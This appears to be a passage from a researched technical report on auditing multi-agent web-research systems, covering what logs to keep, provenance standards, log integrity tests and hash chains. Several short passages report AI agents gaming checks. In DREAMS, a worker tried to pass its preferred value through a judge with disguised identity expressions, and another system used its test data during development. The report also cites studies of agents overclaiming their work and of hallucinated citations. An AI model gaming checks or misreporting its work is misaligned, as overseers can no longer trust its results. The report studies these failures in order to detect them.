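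None of these gains was measured with equal compute. Even the version that starts with one searcher can launch more. The paper's figures for the largest run are also unclear. The run's 25.6 million tokens are exactly 64 times the 0.4 million used by one searcher, and the paper gives 64 both as the number of initial searchers and as the limit on all searches. If both are right, that run could not have made any follow-up searches, which are the main idea of the system.

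The graph accounts for a modest share of Argus's improvement over its searcher alone. With eight initial searchers, Argus scored 74.5% on BrowseComp. Removing the support and contradiction labels from the Navigator's final view lowered the score to 72.0%, and replacing the graph with a plain list of the same evidence and claims lowered it to 69.3%. The plain list still scored 14 points higher than the searcher alone. Most of the gain therefore came from collecting evidence across searchers and following up on it, which a team could do without building a graph.

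### How far an evidence graph can be audited

Zhang and colleagues call the answer and its graph together "a fully auditable answer". The graph improves on a list of citations because an auditor can start from a claim, follow its links to the sources, and see the evidence for and against it. The graph can also include rejected answers and the reasons for rejecting them, which a finished report would normally leave out.

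But the graph has no nodes for queries or result lists. If the filing is missing from the graph, the auditor cannot tell whether a searcher saw it among its ten results and passed over it, or whether no searcher ever looked for it. A search that returned nothing useful also leaves no node, so the graph cannot support a claim that a board has not changed.

The Navigator selects again when it turns a trajectory into nodes, so a finding can be missing because the searcher never found it or because the Navigator did not copy it over. The searcher works from extracts, which may lack the decisive sentence. A model also assigns the labels, so they can be wrong. Merging by web address prevents one page from counting twice, but copies of the same press release on two websites would still count as two sources.

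In the printed example, six evidence nodes count against the first student, but the text describes only one, the date of the thesis. It also skips several rounds of each searcher's work. The stored graph presumably contains the other five nodes, but the skipped rounds would appear only in the trajectories. An auditor needs the graph to check the reasons for an answer and the trajectories to check the search.

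### Planning upfront or as evidence arrives

Argus chooses its follow-up searches as the evidence comes in, while other systems plan the whole investigation before the first search. *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) compares these approaches within one system. Its supervisor builds a graph of tasks, linking each task to those whose results it needs. It adds a few tasks at a time and waits for their results before adding more.

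Each searcher returns a short report with its answer, an explanation, the main steps it took, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of uncertainties. The supervisor marks the task "Success", "Uncertain" or "Not Found". A task marked "Uncertain" or "Not Found" gets another attempt with a different search strategy, up to three attempts in total. Independent tasks run in parallel, and a final task writes the answer.

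The researchers compared this method with two others, using the same 32-billion-parameter model. Both of the others made a full plan at the start, but only one repaired it along the way. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks.

| Planning method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add tasks as evidence arrives | 47.3 | 55.3 | 65.0 |
| Full plan, repaired later | 42.0 | 50.5 | 61.0 |
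| Full plan, never changed | 33.3 | 42.7 | 55.0 |

The benchmarks had 150, 103 and 100 questions, and each system answered them once. The top two rows differ by 17 questions out of 353, so the gap could shrink in a repeat. The fixed plan got 44 fewer questions right than the growing one, which is much firmer evidence that a supervisor should be able to revise its plan.

The repaired early plan also used 18% to 40% more tokens than the plan that grew step by step, depending on the benchmark. On BrowseComp-Plus, 40% of its searcher runs contributed nothing to the final answer, compared with 25% for the step-by-step plan.

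DAGent's task graph suits an auditor because the program never deletes a task or changes its links, so the auditor can see which results each task had when it started. A system that repairs its plan may delete a task after running it, which leaves a final plan that doesn't match the work that produced the answer. Even in DAGent, a link proves only that a result was available to a later task. The DAGent paper calls a link a stand-in for contribution and does not treat it as proof of cause.

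DAGent also keeps each searcher's full transcript so that later searchers can query it when a short report leaves something out. They did so in 11% to 22% of tasks, and removing the transcripts, which an auditor would also want, lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

### The case for a single agent

Controlled comparisons are much less favourable to teams of agents than Anthropic's internal test. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget throughout. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

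- independent agents, whose separate outputs the program combines
- a centralised team with an orchestrator, the closest match to a supervisor and searcher system
- a decentralised team, whose members send messages to one another
- a hybrid of the centralised and decentralised designs

The centralised team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. On web browsing, the task closest to research, the decentralised team did best, with a gain of 9.2%. These are all relative changes. Anthropic's 90.2% came from different models and a different test, so it is not directly comparable with the 9.2%, but the 9.2% is the better guide to what a team adds when its budget is no larger than a single agent's.

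The orchestrator did help contain mistakes. The study's measure of how much errors multiply was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for the centralised team, where the orchestrator could catch an error before it reached the answer.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. That threshold is rough, since their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, and later results do not fully match it. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a single agent scored 51.5 on Deep Research Bench II, which grades reports against points taken from expert reports, while the paper's own multi-agent method scored 55.2. The multi-agent method read slightly fewer tokens than the single agent but wrote nearly three times as many. With a second model, it raised the score from 52.8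 to 55.7. With both models, one of the three rival multi-agent methods scored lower than the single agent.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the steps of a task depend on one another. In some tasks, there is a point where the next part needs only one result from the part before it. In the question about the Sydney Opera House, the search for the prize needs only the architect's name from the previous search. The researchers call such a link a bridge edge and recommend splitting the work only there. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, where steps are more tightly connected, the single agent beat all four multi-agent methods with both models.

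A good split can save a lot of reading. Suppose a run has T steps, each step adds one unit of text, and the agent rereads everything before it at each step. The total reading is

0 + 1 + … + (T − 1) = T(T − 1)/2

If each step adds one unit of context and rereads all earlier units, a 100-step run rereads 4,950 units. Two 50-step runs reread 1,225 units each, plus at most 50 for carrying one result through the second run, or about 2,500 in total. This assumes that the right place to split the task is known, that neither version compresses its context, and that splitting adds no steps. In practice, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams of agents use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks, because they duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise results for one another.

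There is also a theoretical argument against splitting. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) bases it on the data processing inequality. If D is the original material, R a report written only from D, and A an answer written only from R, then

I(D; A) ≤ I(D; R)

where I measures how much information two things share. The answer cannot recover anything about the material that the report left out. In the paper's experiments with three families of models, a single agent matched or beat multi-agent systems when both could use the same number of tokens for reasoning.

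The inequality limits how much information gets through, but it does not describe how well a model uses the information it receives. The models in PolitNuggets did better with selected passages than with full pages. A supervisor can also order another search when a report is too thin. The argument is therefore strongest for reasoning problems with little text and weaker for research across hundreds of pages.

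The same limit applies to much of the other evidence for single agents. *PACE* (2026) reviews comparisons at matched budgets, many of which concern debate, where agents criticise one another's answers. In one comparison, sampling a single model several times and taking the most common answer matched or beat debate in 93% of settings. This is a good reason to avoid debate as a default, but debate does not address the problem of too much retrieved text, which separate searchers are meant to solve.

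Anthropic now advises developers to start with one agent. It has seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then find that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well. It recommends splitting the work among agents when irrelevant material crowds the context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, or when one agent has too many tools to choose from. It says parallel searchers mainly make the research more thorough, and that a team often takes longer overall than a single agent. This is consistent with the earlier 90% time saving, which compared parallel subagents with subagents working one after another.

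For a research task, this favours a single agent when each search depends closely on the one before, or when the material fits comfortably in the agent's context. Separate searchers make more sense when the parts of the task are independent and each produces a lot of text, as in researching the boards of many companies. The table shows how each design affects an audit, assuming the program saves the records the design naturally produces.

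| Design | When it pays | What its log shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Steps depend closely on one another, or the material fits in one context | The whole search in one sequence | What the agent could still see after the program shortened its context |
| One searcher at a time, short reports (CoDA, SCAD) | Each task produces much text but a short result | Everything the supervisor knew at each decision | What the searcher saw and rejected, unless the program saves its trajectory |
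| Parallel searchers (Anthropic, Open Deep Research) | The topics are independent and breadth justifies the cost | Which searcher covered which topic | Findings that one searcher had and another needed |
| Evidence graph (Argus) | Sources conflict, or many searchers cover the same question | The support for each claim and the evidence against it | Queries, failed searches, and results that never became nodes |
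| Growing task graph (DAGent) | Early findings determine the later questions | The order of tasks, their inputs and the repeated attempts | Whether an available result influenced the answer |

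## What the log must record

An auditor can use only what the program saved during the run. Running the system again won't recover the rest, because the model may choose different queries, and the pages and search rankings may have changed. So the developer has to decide before the first run what to record.

The log must record whether a document got past each of the five points at which evidence can be lost. It must also record the run's settings, the handoffs and the stopping decision, which help explain why a document was lost.

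### The events and their fields

Every record needs a permanent ID, a time, the name of the agent that acted, and the ID of its parent, which is the record that led to it. Parallel searchers produce records that overlap, so times alone are not enough to identify a record's parent. The table lists the other fields.

| Event | Fields | Audit question that fails without them |
|---|---|---|
| Run header | User's exact request; model requested and model that answered; prompts and tool definitions; search engine; limits on calls, attempts and tokens | Which system produced this report, and under what rules? |
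| Supervisor turn | Full input; gap list before and after; completed attempts on each gap; instruction to the searcher | Did the supervisor ask for the missing fact, and what did it know at the time? |
| Query | Exact words and filters; search tool; error message, if any | Did any search aim at the fact, or did the search tool fail? |
| Result list | Rank, address, title and snippet of each result; which results the model saw | Could the searcher have chosen the document? |
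| Page fetch | Address requested and final address; status; content hash; full text; text given to the model | Did the searcher receive the page, and what was on it that day? |
| Archived passage | Exact text; its position on the page; hash of the page; searcher's note | Do these words come from that page? |
| Handoff | Text the searcher sent; text the supervisor received; IDs of passages; open questions | Did the finding reach the supervisor? |
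| Stopping decision | What ended the run; stated reason; open gaps; unused budget | Did the supervisor finish, give up or run out of calls? |
| Report sentence | Text; IDs of the passages behind it; model call that wrote it | What evidence supports this sentence? |

For each search, the log must record both the results that the search engine returned and those that the searcher saw. If the tool cuts a list of 20 results to 10, the searcher could not have chosen the one at rank 14. If the program picks some results at random, the log must also record the probability of each pick, which helps to estimate omissions later.

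The status of a page fetch is the code the website returned, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page. A 200 is weak evidence that the searcher got the right text, because a login page can return it too. The content hash is a short code that a program computes from the page. Changing a single character gives a different hash, so an auditor can check whether a stored copy matches the page the searcher received. When a tool gives the model only extracts, the log must also include the full page. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the tool left out a sentence or the page never contained it.

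The log should record the standard the supervisor used to decide whether to stop. If the system sets conditions for sufficient evidence in advance, as *Don't Stop Early* proposes, the log should include them. An auditor can then compare those conditions with the evidence the searcher found, rather than rely on the supervisor's claim that a gap was minor.

The program should write the log, because a model's account of its own searches can be wrong. NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, the documentation for a research system with an orchestrator and subagents, describes one way to do this. A layer of the program intercepts every tool call and keeps a registry of the addresses that search tools return. Once the report is finished, ordinary code checks every citation against the registry, removes any it cannot match, and logs a reason for each removal.

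Checking citations against the registry catches invented sources, but it doesn't show that an agent opened the cited page, because the registry contains every address that a search returned. The matching is also loose, so a cited address can pass if it lies below a retrieved one on the same site, as /filings/2026/november lies below /filings/2026. To establish more than a match, an audit needs the page fetch and the archived passage.

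### One sentence traced back to its instruction

Suppose a report on company boards contains the sentence "Ana Reyes joined Larkfield's board in November." Both names are invented. The records behind the sentence might look like this:

```
ID    Event              Parent       Content
r1    run header         none         "List the current directors of these companies ..."
s4    supervisor turn    r1           "Find anyone who has joined or left

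Larkfield's board since May."
q9    query              s4           Larkfield director appointed filing
l9    result list        q9           10 results, all seen by the model;

rank 6 is a regulatory filing
f12   page fetch         l9, rank 6   status 200; hash 7be1...
p5    archived passage   f12          characters 1840-1906: "The Board appointed

Ana Reyes as a director on 9 November."
h4    handoff            s4           one new director; see p5
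w31   report sentence    p5           "Ana Reyes joined Larkfield's board in November."
```

The auditor starts at w31 and reads passage p5, which supports the sentence. The parent of p5 is page fetch f12. A program can recompute the hash of the stored page and confirm that the quoted words appear at the recorded position. The parent of f12 is result list l9, where the filing was sixth, and the parent of l9 is query q9. The query's parent is s4, in which the supervisor asked for changes to the board.

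Code can check every link in this chain except the one between the sentence and the passage. Someone has to read both to judge whether the passage supports the sentence. For example, if Reyes was appointed on 9 November but takes up the seat in January, the sentence has the date wrong even though the link is valid.

The chain would also be much weaker if w31 cited handoff h4 instead of p5, because a model wrote the handoff and the auditor would reach another claim instead of a source. *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with numbers. Its system has a supervisor and several workers that simulate materials using density functional theory, which calculates a material's properties from quantum mechanics. The program stores each tool result under a permanent ID, and an agent that uses a number has to name the result it came from. During development, a number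 with no valid source went through the calculation x + 0. The output had an ID, so the number appeared to have a source.

The researchers added a model to judge such calculations. In a later test, a series of trial calculations failed to settle on a value for one setting, and a worker tried to register its preferred value of 80 by entering the expression x₀, which the judge rejected. The worker's reasoning then included the question of whether the tool checked for mathematical identity or "only SYNTACTIC identity". At the supervisor's suggestion, it tried x₀ × 1.0, and the judge rejected that too. The agents eventually ran more calculations, which showed that they needed a value of 95.

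A research system can prevent the equivalent mistake by accepting only archived passages as sources for report sentences. If it also accepts handoffs and running summaries, an unsupported claim can appear to have a source just because one agent passed it to another.

### The kinds of record that systems already produce

Few systems save one log with all these events. Most produce several partial records, each for a different purpose.

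A message transcript contains, in order, the text that passed between one model and the program. It is usually the best record of what that model saw. But each searcher has its own transcript, so the auditor needs shared IDs to match a handoff to the instruction that led to it.

Tracing tools save spans, each of which describes one operation, with its start and end times, its parent span and a set of named attributes. The spans of a run form a tree in which a search might sit below the searcher that ran it. Developers use traces mainly to find slow, expensive or failed operations, so a trace may contain little of the text involved.

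A checkpoint is a copy of the program's state at one moment, which developers can return to and continue from. The state of NVIDIA's research agent, for example, includes the conversation, a to-do list, a set of files and the status of each subagent. But what happened between two checkpoints may be lost. If the supervisor adds a gap to its list and deletes it before the next checkpoint, neither checkpoint contains it.

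Frequent checkpoints reduce this problem. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific data analysis that saves a checkpoint after every action. For each of the lead agent's queries, the system keeps the query, the report that came back and, where relevant, a snapshot of the code. An audit agent can then search these records and rerun parts of the work. In one project, audit agents found that the system had used its test data while developing a model. The researchers identified the round responsible, restored an earlier checkpoint, closed the loophole and repeated the work.

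Queen and colleagues also planted errors in finished research and asked reviewers to find them. The share of reported findings that matched a planted error was nine times as high for reviewers with an audit agent as for those with only the paper and code. The reviewers with the agent had both better records and a model to read them, so the test doesn't show how much the records contributed.

The archive contains the evidence the searcher kept, but no record of failed searches or pages it passed over. A provenance graph connects each output to the material and operations that produced it. An auditor can use it to trace w31 to s4 easily, but it can contain only the links that the program or the agents recorded.

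A developer can use traces for timing, transcripts for the text and the archive for sources, provided all three share the same IDs. The developer can then build a provenance graph from those records at any time.

### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for traces, so tools from different companies can exchange them. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the attribute names for model calls, tool calls and searches.

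OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls well. It has one attribute for the model that the program requested and another for the model that answered. In its example, a program requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". Other attributes record the settings, the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped writing. That reason is easy to misread in an audit, because "stop" means that a single response ended, not that the supervisor ended the research.

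The conventions define a retrieval span for requests to a search system or a vector database (a store that finds texts by similarity of meaning). The query text and the retrieved documents are both "opt-in", so a program records them only if the developer turns them on. With the default settings, a trace can show that a search ran at 14:02 without error, but not what the searcher looked for or found.

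Even with both turned on, the auditor gets only part of a result list. Each document should have an ID and a relevance score. The span has no standard attribute for the snippet, whether the result reached the model, or whether the model later opened the page. Opening a page would normally appear as a separate tool call, and the developer has to add custom attributes for the content hash and the search result that led to the page.

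Recording the text of prompts and responses is also opt-in. An earlier version of the conventions, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, lists privacy and data size among the reasons to let developers turn this recording off. The current conventions also let a program shorten messages before saving them, so an auditor has to check whether it did. Many tracing set-ups keep only a sample of their traces, which is enough to measure typical response times, but an audit needs the whole run.

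Agent spans can record when a program starts an agent, makes a plan or calls a tool. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) points out that these spans appear only if the software produces them and don't reveal a model's private reasoning. For example, a gateway that handles a company's model calls can log those calls, but it can't record a search that doesn't pass through it.

The conventions are also unfinished. Version 1.40 added the retrieval span, according to Greptime (2026). In June 2026 the project moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository, which on 21 August was still marked as in development and had no official release. A log should therefore record which version of the conventions it follows, because attribute names can change between versions.

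If the searcher runs on another company's servers, the task has to include the ID of the supervisor's instruction. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, calls for audits to link a user's request to the resulting actions across company boundaries. It is still a proposal, and developers can't yet assume that outside services will return the records they need.

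### What W3C PROV and its extensions add

PROV is a general standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for describing where data came from. *PROV-DM*, which defines the standard's data model, presents provenance as a basis for judging whether something is reliable. The model has three main classes. An entity is a piece of data, such as a page. An activity is something that happens, such as fetching the page. An agent is the person or software responsible, so the term is broader in PROV than it is for language models.

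Two relations are enough to write out most of the Larkfield example:

```
sentence     wasGeneratedBy  writing        writing     used  passage
passage      wasGeneratedBy  archiving      archiving   used  page
page         wasGeneratedBy  fetching       fetching    used  result list
result list  wasGeneratedBy  searching      searching   used  query
query        wasGeneratedBy  model call     model call  used  instruction
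```

Each line leads from a piece of data to the activity that produced it, then to the data that activity used. A third relation, wasAssociatedWith, connects each activity to the searcher or the supervisor.

PROV has no classes for prompts or model calls, so Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) add them in *PROV-AGENT*. In their extension, a tool execution can depend on one or more model invocations. Each invocation uses a prompt and a model, and generates a response that the graph attributes to an AI agent. Software called Flowcept captures these records when a developer marks a tool with one line of code and sends model calls through a wrapper.

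With these links, an auditor can find which input led to a decision and which later outputs an error affected. Souza and colleagues illustrated this with a system in which a model chooses a metal 3D printer's settings for each layer. One bad choice can affect every layer after it, much as a wrong finding can affect a supervisor's later instructions. They describe the evaluation as preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, and they give no measure of how often the graph leads to the right cause.

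PROV-AGENT can represent a search as a tool execution, with the query as input and the result list as output, but it has no special classes for queries, ranks or web pages. Each result needs its own entity, because if the developer stores the whole list as a single object, the graph won't show which result the searcher opened.

Provenance is hard to use for finding omissions because an auditor who starts from the report can only reach material that contributed to it. A filing that appeared at rank 6 in the search results but was never opened has no link to any sentence in the report. To find it, the auditor has to start from the queries and work forward through every result.

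### Shortening the context without losing the record

The log should keep everything, including material that is no longer in the model's context. The model can't hold everything from a long run, so a program has to remove old material from the context as the run continues.

At the end of each stage of work, the agents in DREAMS write a structured report, and a judge model checks its claims and the chain of results behind them. Once the report passes, the program moves the steps behind it to an archive and replaces them in the active history with a single summary. The archived steps keep their original numbers, and agents can read them but not change them.

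A search system could work the same way when it closes a gap. The program would store the queries, result lists and pages, and leave the supervisor a short finding with the IDs of its passages. It should also log which steps it removed and the summary it put in their place. Otherwise an auditor might assume the supervisor could still see a removed page when it chose its next instruction.

Waiting for verification makes the summary more trustworthy, but the judge can miss errors. When Wang and colleagues tested their judge on 145 tool calls, some with a planted defect, it missed five defects and raised two false alarms. In one simulation, a judge accepted an untested value during the work. The judge of the final report rejected it after following the whole chain of sources, which required the earlier records.

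Checking everything takes many tokens. The full version of DREAMS used about 13 times as many input tokens as a version without the checks. In one run of the harder task, the judges accounted for 36% of the input tokens, and the agents' calls to the system's shared memory for 39%. Only 81% of the essential steps succeeded in the version without the checks, but its answer was still within 0.2% of a human expert's, partly because its errors cancelled out.

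Logging uses no tokens if the program writes the records and no model reads them during the run. An operator can therefore record every run and reserve checks that use many tokens for the most important reports.

### Storage, privacy and copyright

Text takes up little space. At four characters per token, the raw pages behind a typical PolitNuggets biography take up roughly 1.2 megabytes, and the pages for the whole test set take up about half a gigabyte. PDFs and images take more space.

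A log that saves the model's full input at every step stores all the earlier messages again each time, and these repeated messages can waste far more space than the pages do. Saving each message once and listing the IDs of the messages in each input preserves the same information. The program can store pages the same way, keeping one copy for each content hash and adding a new copy only when the page changes.

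Privacy is harder to deal with. A user's request may contain confidential plans, and a query about a named person is personal data even if the search finds nothing. OpenTelemetry warns that messages and query text may contain sensitive information. The operator can keep the text in a separate store with tighter access and a shorter retention period, and keep the IDs, times, statuses and hashes in the main log. After the operator deletes the text, the main log still shows that a search took place.

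A hash cannot replace the text, however. If the operator has deleted its copy and the website has changed the page, the auditor can show that the page is different but not what it used to contain. Hashing a query doesn't make it anonymous either, because anyone who suspects which name it contains can hash the likely wording and compare the result with the logged hash.

Cached pages are also copies of other people's work. Whether an operator may keep them, or give them to an outside auditor, depends on the country, the purpose and sometimes the website's terms. Keeping full pages under restricted access and sharing only the relevant passages reduces the legal risk, but an auditor who gets only those passages cannot check what the searcher left out.

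### Whether the law requires such a log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs, but as of December 2026 that duty doesn't yet apply. The rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, covers systems used in areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and AI in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Companies that use high-risk systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months, subject to data protection law, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for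 providers. A general research assistant doesn't become high-risk just by searching the web, though one that investigates job applicants might. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 mostly describes what logs must help people do, such as identify risks and monitor the system. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, so a company could comply without saving every list of search results.

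## Checking the log before relying on it

An incomplete log can make a careful search look careless. If the record of one query is missing, an auditor may conclude that no searcher looked for a regulatory filing, when in fact a searcher looked and found nothing. Gaps do less harm to positive findings, because a record of a page fetch is still evidence of the fetch, whatever else is missing. The auditor should therefore test the log before concluding anything from what it doesn't contain:

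1. The sequence numbers have no gaps.
2. Every task the supervisor assigned has a handoff.
3. Every address cited in the report has a page fetch.
4. Every archived passage matches the stored copy of its page.
5. The number of logged calls matches the number on the provider's bill.
6. The records come from the tool layer, the part of the program that carries out tool calls, and not from the model's own account.

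### Missing records and missing handoffs

For the first test, the program has to number the records consecutively as it writes them. If the log jumps from 43 to 45, record 44 is missing. But there will be no gap if the program never recorded an event or if someone cut off the end of the log. The stopping decision should be the last record, so if it is missing, either the run crashed or the log lost its ending.

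For the second test, the auditor pairs each of the supervisor's instructions with a handoff. If an instruction has no handoff, the searcher may have crashed, the run may have reached its call limit, or the program may have lost the record.

The log must also include the searcher's trajectory, which may be stored separately. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports with their tool calls. The coding tools they used stored subagents' activity in different ways, so they first had to collect those records and add them to the main transcript. Otherwise, they would have counted as unread every file that only a subagent had read.

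If a program shortened an agent's context before the handoff, the log should list what it removed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also proposes storing a hash of the full transcript, which lets an auditor check that the saved copy is unchanged.

### Cited pages with no fetch event

Before running the third test, the auditor has to follow redirects and remove tracking codes from addresses, or one page may look like two. If a citation still has no matching fetch, the agent may have relied on a search snippet, remembered the address from its training, or invented it. The fetch may also be missing from the log.

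*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart from outside. The researchers studied 13,929 answers from 11 search models, collected in March and April 2025 on LMArena, a service that gives each user's question to two models. For each answer, they counted the distinct pages in the search log and subtracted those the answer cited. They call the difference the attribution gap.

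| | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Sonar (Perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

The researchers think GPT-4o's median gap of zero is more likely to reflect a trimmed log than perfect citation. If a provider lists only the pages that the answer cites, the gap will be zero however many pages the model read. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations were absent from its log, and in limited testing OpenAI's website showed far more page visits than the log did. The model could also have reproduced the missing 7% of addresses from its training data, so the evidence for trimming is strong but not conclusive.

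The researchers also estimated the gap for a typical question about current affairs, with five search results and an answer of median length. They multiplied the chance of any gap by the average size of a gap when there is one:

E[gap] = P(gap > 0) × E[gap | gap > 0]

This gave 0.18 pages for GPT-4o, 3.04 for Gemini and 3.12 for Sonar. In a separate comparison of models answering the same question, each extra page in a model's log was associated with 0.19 to 0.45 extra citations. The variance in this rate was nearly eight times as large among models from the same company as between companies. An auditor therefore needs to know the exact model and search settings, because the provider is a weak guide to how a system cites.

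The study treats every logged page as one the model read and found relevant. The logs don't show this, so some of Sonar's uncited pages may be results that the model was right to skip. Gemini's missing citations may partly reflect its output format. The researchers counted only addresses and numbered references in the text of an answer, while *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's interface returned sources in separate fields a year later.

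### What search interfaces disclose now

OpenAI's interface for developers now returns more information about web searches than it did in spring 2025. A developer complained then, in the forum thread *Getting the real sources from API*, that it returned only the addresses in the answer, while ChatGPT's website showed more. OpenAI's current documentation, *Web search*, describes separate records for searching, opening a page and looking for text within a page. The last two are available only with reasoning models. According to Agent Ecosystem Testing's *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, developers can also request the list of sources behind each search, but only through one of OpenAI's two main interfaces.

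Search records can still be incomplete. According to OpenAI's documentation, a search record will "usually (but not always)" include the queries. A developer in the forum thread *Responses API* found that 5 of 10 search records listed sources but no query. An auditor could see what such a search returned but couldn't judge whether it was meant to find the missing fact.

Seo and colleagues collected citations from five providers in March and April 2026. Anthropic's interface, for example, returned a passage of cited text with its address, while Perplexity's returned numbered markers and a list of addresses. These fields are for tracing citations, so a developer who wants a full record is better off giving the searcher a search tool run by the developer's own program, which receives every result before the model does.

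### Archived passages and lost pages

The fourth test applies the hash and position checks from the Larkfield example to every archived passage. Differences in spacing or character encoding can cause false alarms, so the log should record which version of the page's text the positions refer to. A real mismatch means the passage changed after the searcher read it, or the archive linked it to the wrong page.

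If the program kept no copy of a page, the auditor has to fetch it again, which often fails. Seo and colleagues gave ten search models 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, then tried to fetch every page the answers cited. They failed to retrieve 41.7% of the 396,670 distinct addresses, and the failed addresses accounted for 36.8% of all citations.

Few of these pages had vanished. Nearly half of the failed addresses (48.6%) led to sites that blocked automated visitors or needed a browser to run code that the crawler couldn't handle. Another 26.1% were PDFs or office documents, which the crawler didn't process. Only 0.5% had a domain that had expired or that the crawler couldn't find.

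The failure rate was highest for forums and question-and-answer sites, at 67.9%, followed by social media and blogs at 55.0%. News sites had a rate of 19.6%. Commercial and other unclassified sites had a rate of 28.6% but accounted for the most failures because the models cited so many of them. These rates are approximate because the paper's counts by site type add up to more than its total number of addresses.

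Because the losses are uneven, an auditor who checks only the pages that still load will get a biased sample. In Seo and colleagues' data, forums and question-and-answer sites fell from 16.6% of sources to 8.6% after the crawl. The auditor would therefore examine news articles more thoroughly than forum posts, which are often weaker evidence.

Some of the lost pages are easy to recover. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used a real, automated browser to retry addresses that had returned code 403 (access refused), and found that 99.7% of those pages were live.

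For addresses that really do fail, Rao and colleagues looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed an address with a copy as stale and one without a copy as hallucinated, meaning it probably never existed. In reports from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent, 18.5% of addresses failed (5.2% stale and 13.3% hallucinated). For OpenAI's agent, 10.1% failed (6.6% stale and 3.5% hallucinated).

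The Wayback Machine lacks copies of many real pages, so a missing copy doesn't prove that an agent invented an address. If the searcher opened the page, a fetch record with a stored copy would show that the address was real.

### Logged calls against the bill

OpenAI charges for each search, so its bill contains a search count that the research program didn't produce. If the bill shows 212 searches and the log shows 207, the auditor knows to look for five missing records. The comparison is much easier if the operator gives each run its own billing code, because otherwise a bill may combine many runs.

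The totals in the log and on the bill can differ for harmless reasons. If a search times out and the program retries it, the provider may charge for both attempts while the log contains only one. Equal totals don't show that the queries in the log are the ones the searcher ran. They also may not reveal that a page opening is missing from the log, because the charge is for searches, according to OpenAI's documentation.

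### How a hash chain exposes changes

The tests so far can catch lost records, but they can miss careful edits that keep the log's numbers and totals consistent. A hash chain makes such edits easier to detect because each record's hash depends on the record's content and the previous record's hash. In the version that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the first record uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash.

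Here is a chain of three records from the search for Larkfield's directors, in a version where the searcher overlooks the filing. The hashes are invented and shortened, and H is the function that computes them.

```
Record                                        Hash
1  query: Larkfield director appointed        H("GENESIS", record 1) = 4c1a
2  results: 10 addresses, filing at rank 6    H(4c1a, record 2)      = 9e07
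3  fetch: company website, status 200         H(9e07, record 3)      = b352
```

Suppose someone edits the log by deleting the filing from record 2, to hide that the searcher saw it and skipped it. An auditor who recomputes that record's hash gets 17d8 instead of 9e07, so the check fails at record 2. If the editor also changes the stored hash to 17d8, the check fails at record 3, because its hash, b352, was computed from 9e07. But if the editor recomputes record 3's hash too, the chain is consistent. The auditor can then detect the change only by comparing the log with a copy of b352 that someone else saved earlier.

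The operator should therefore send the latest hash to storage that the operator can't rewrite. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, makes this hash available so that operators can put it in locked storage or a public log. Its chain covers a hash of each record's content instead of the content itself, so the operator can later delete private text without breaking the chain.

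*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a chain on an artificial log of 10,000 events by editing and deleting records at ten positions. The chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion at the last record because no later record depended on it. Adding a joint hash for every batch of 100 records exposed these as well.

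They also created forks, in which two people receive different versions of the same run. Each version passed every internal check, and the difference could be detected only with a hash stored outside the system, on a public blockchain. The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so overhead is no reason to leave it out. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient.

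A single chain works better for one searcher than for several working in parallel. *VCT* (2026), which deals with records of chatbot conversations, points out that a linear log can't represent legitimate branches. A research system can give each searcher its own chain, starting with the hash of the supervisor's instruction. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a similar link when one agent delegates work to another.

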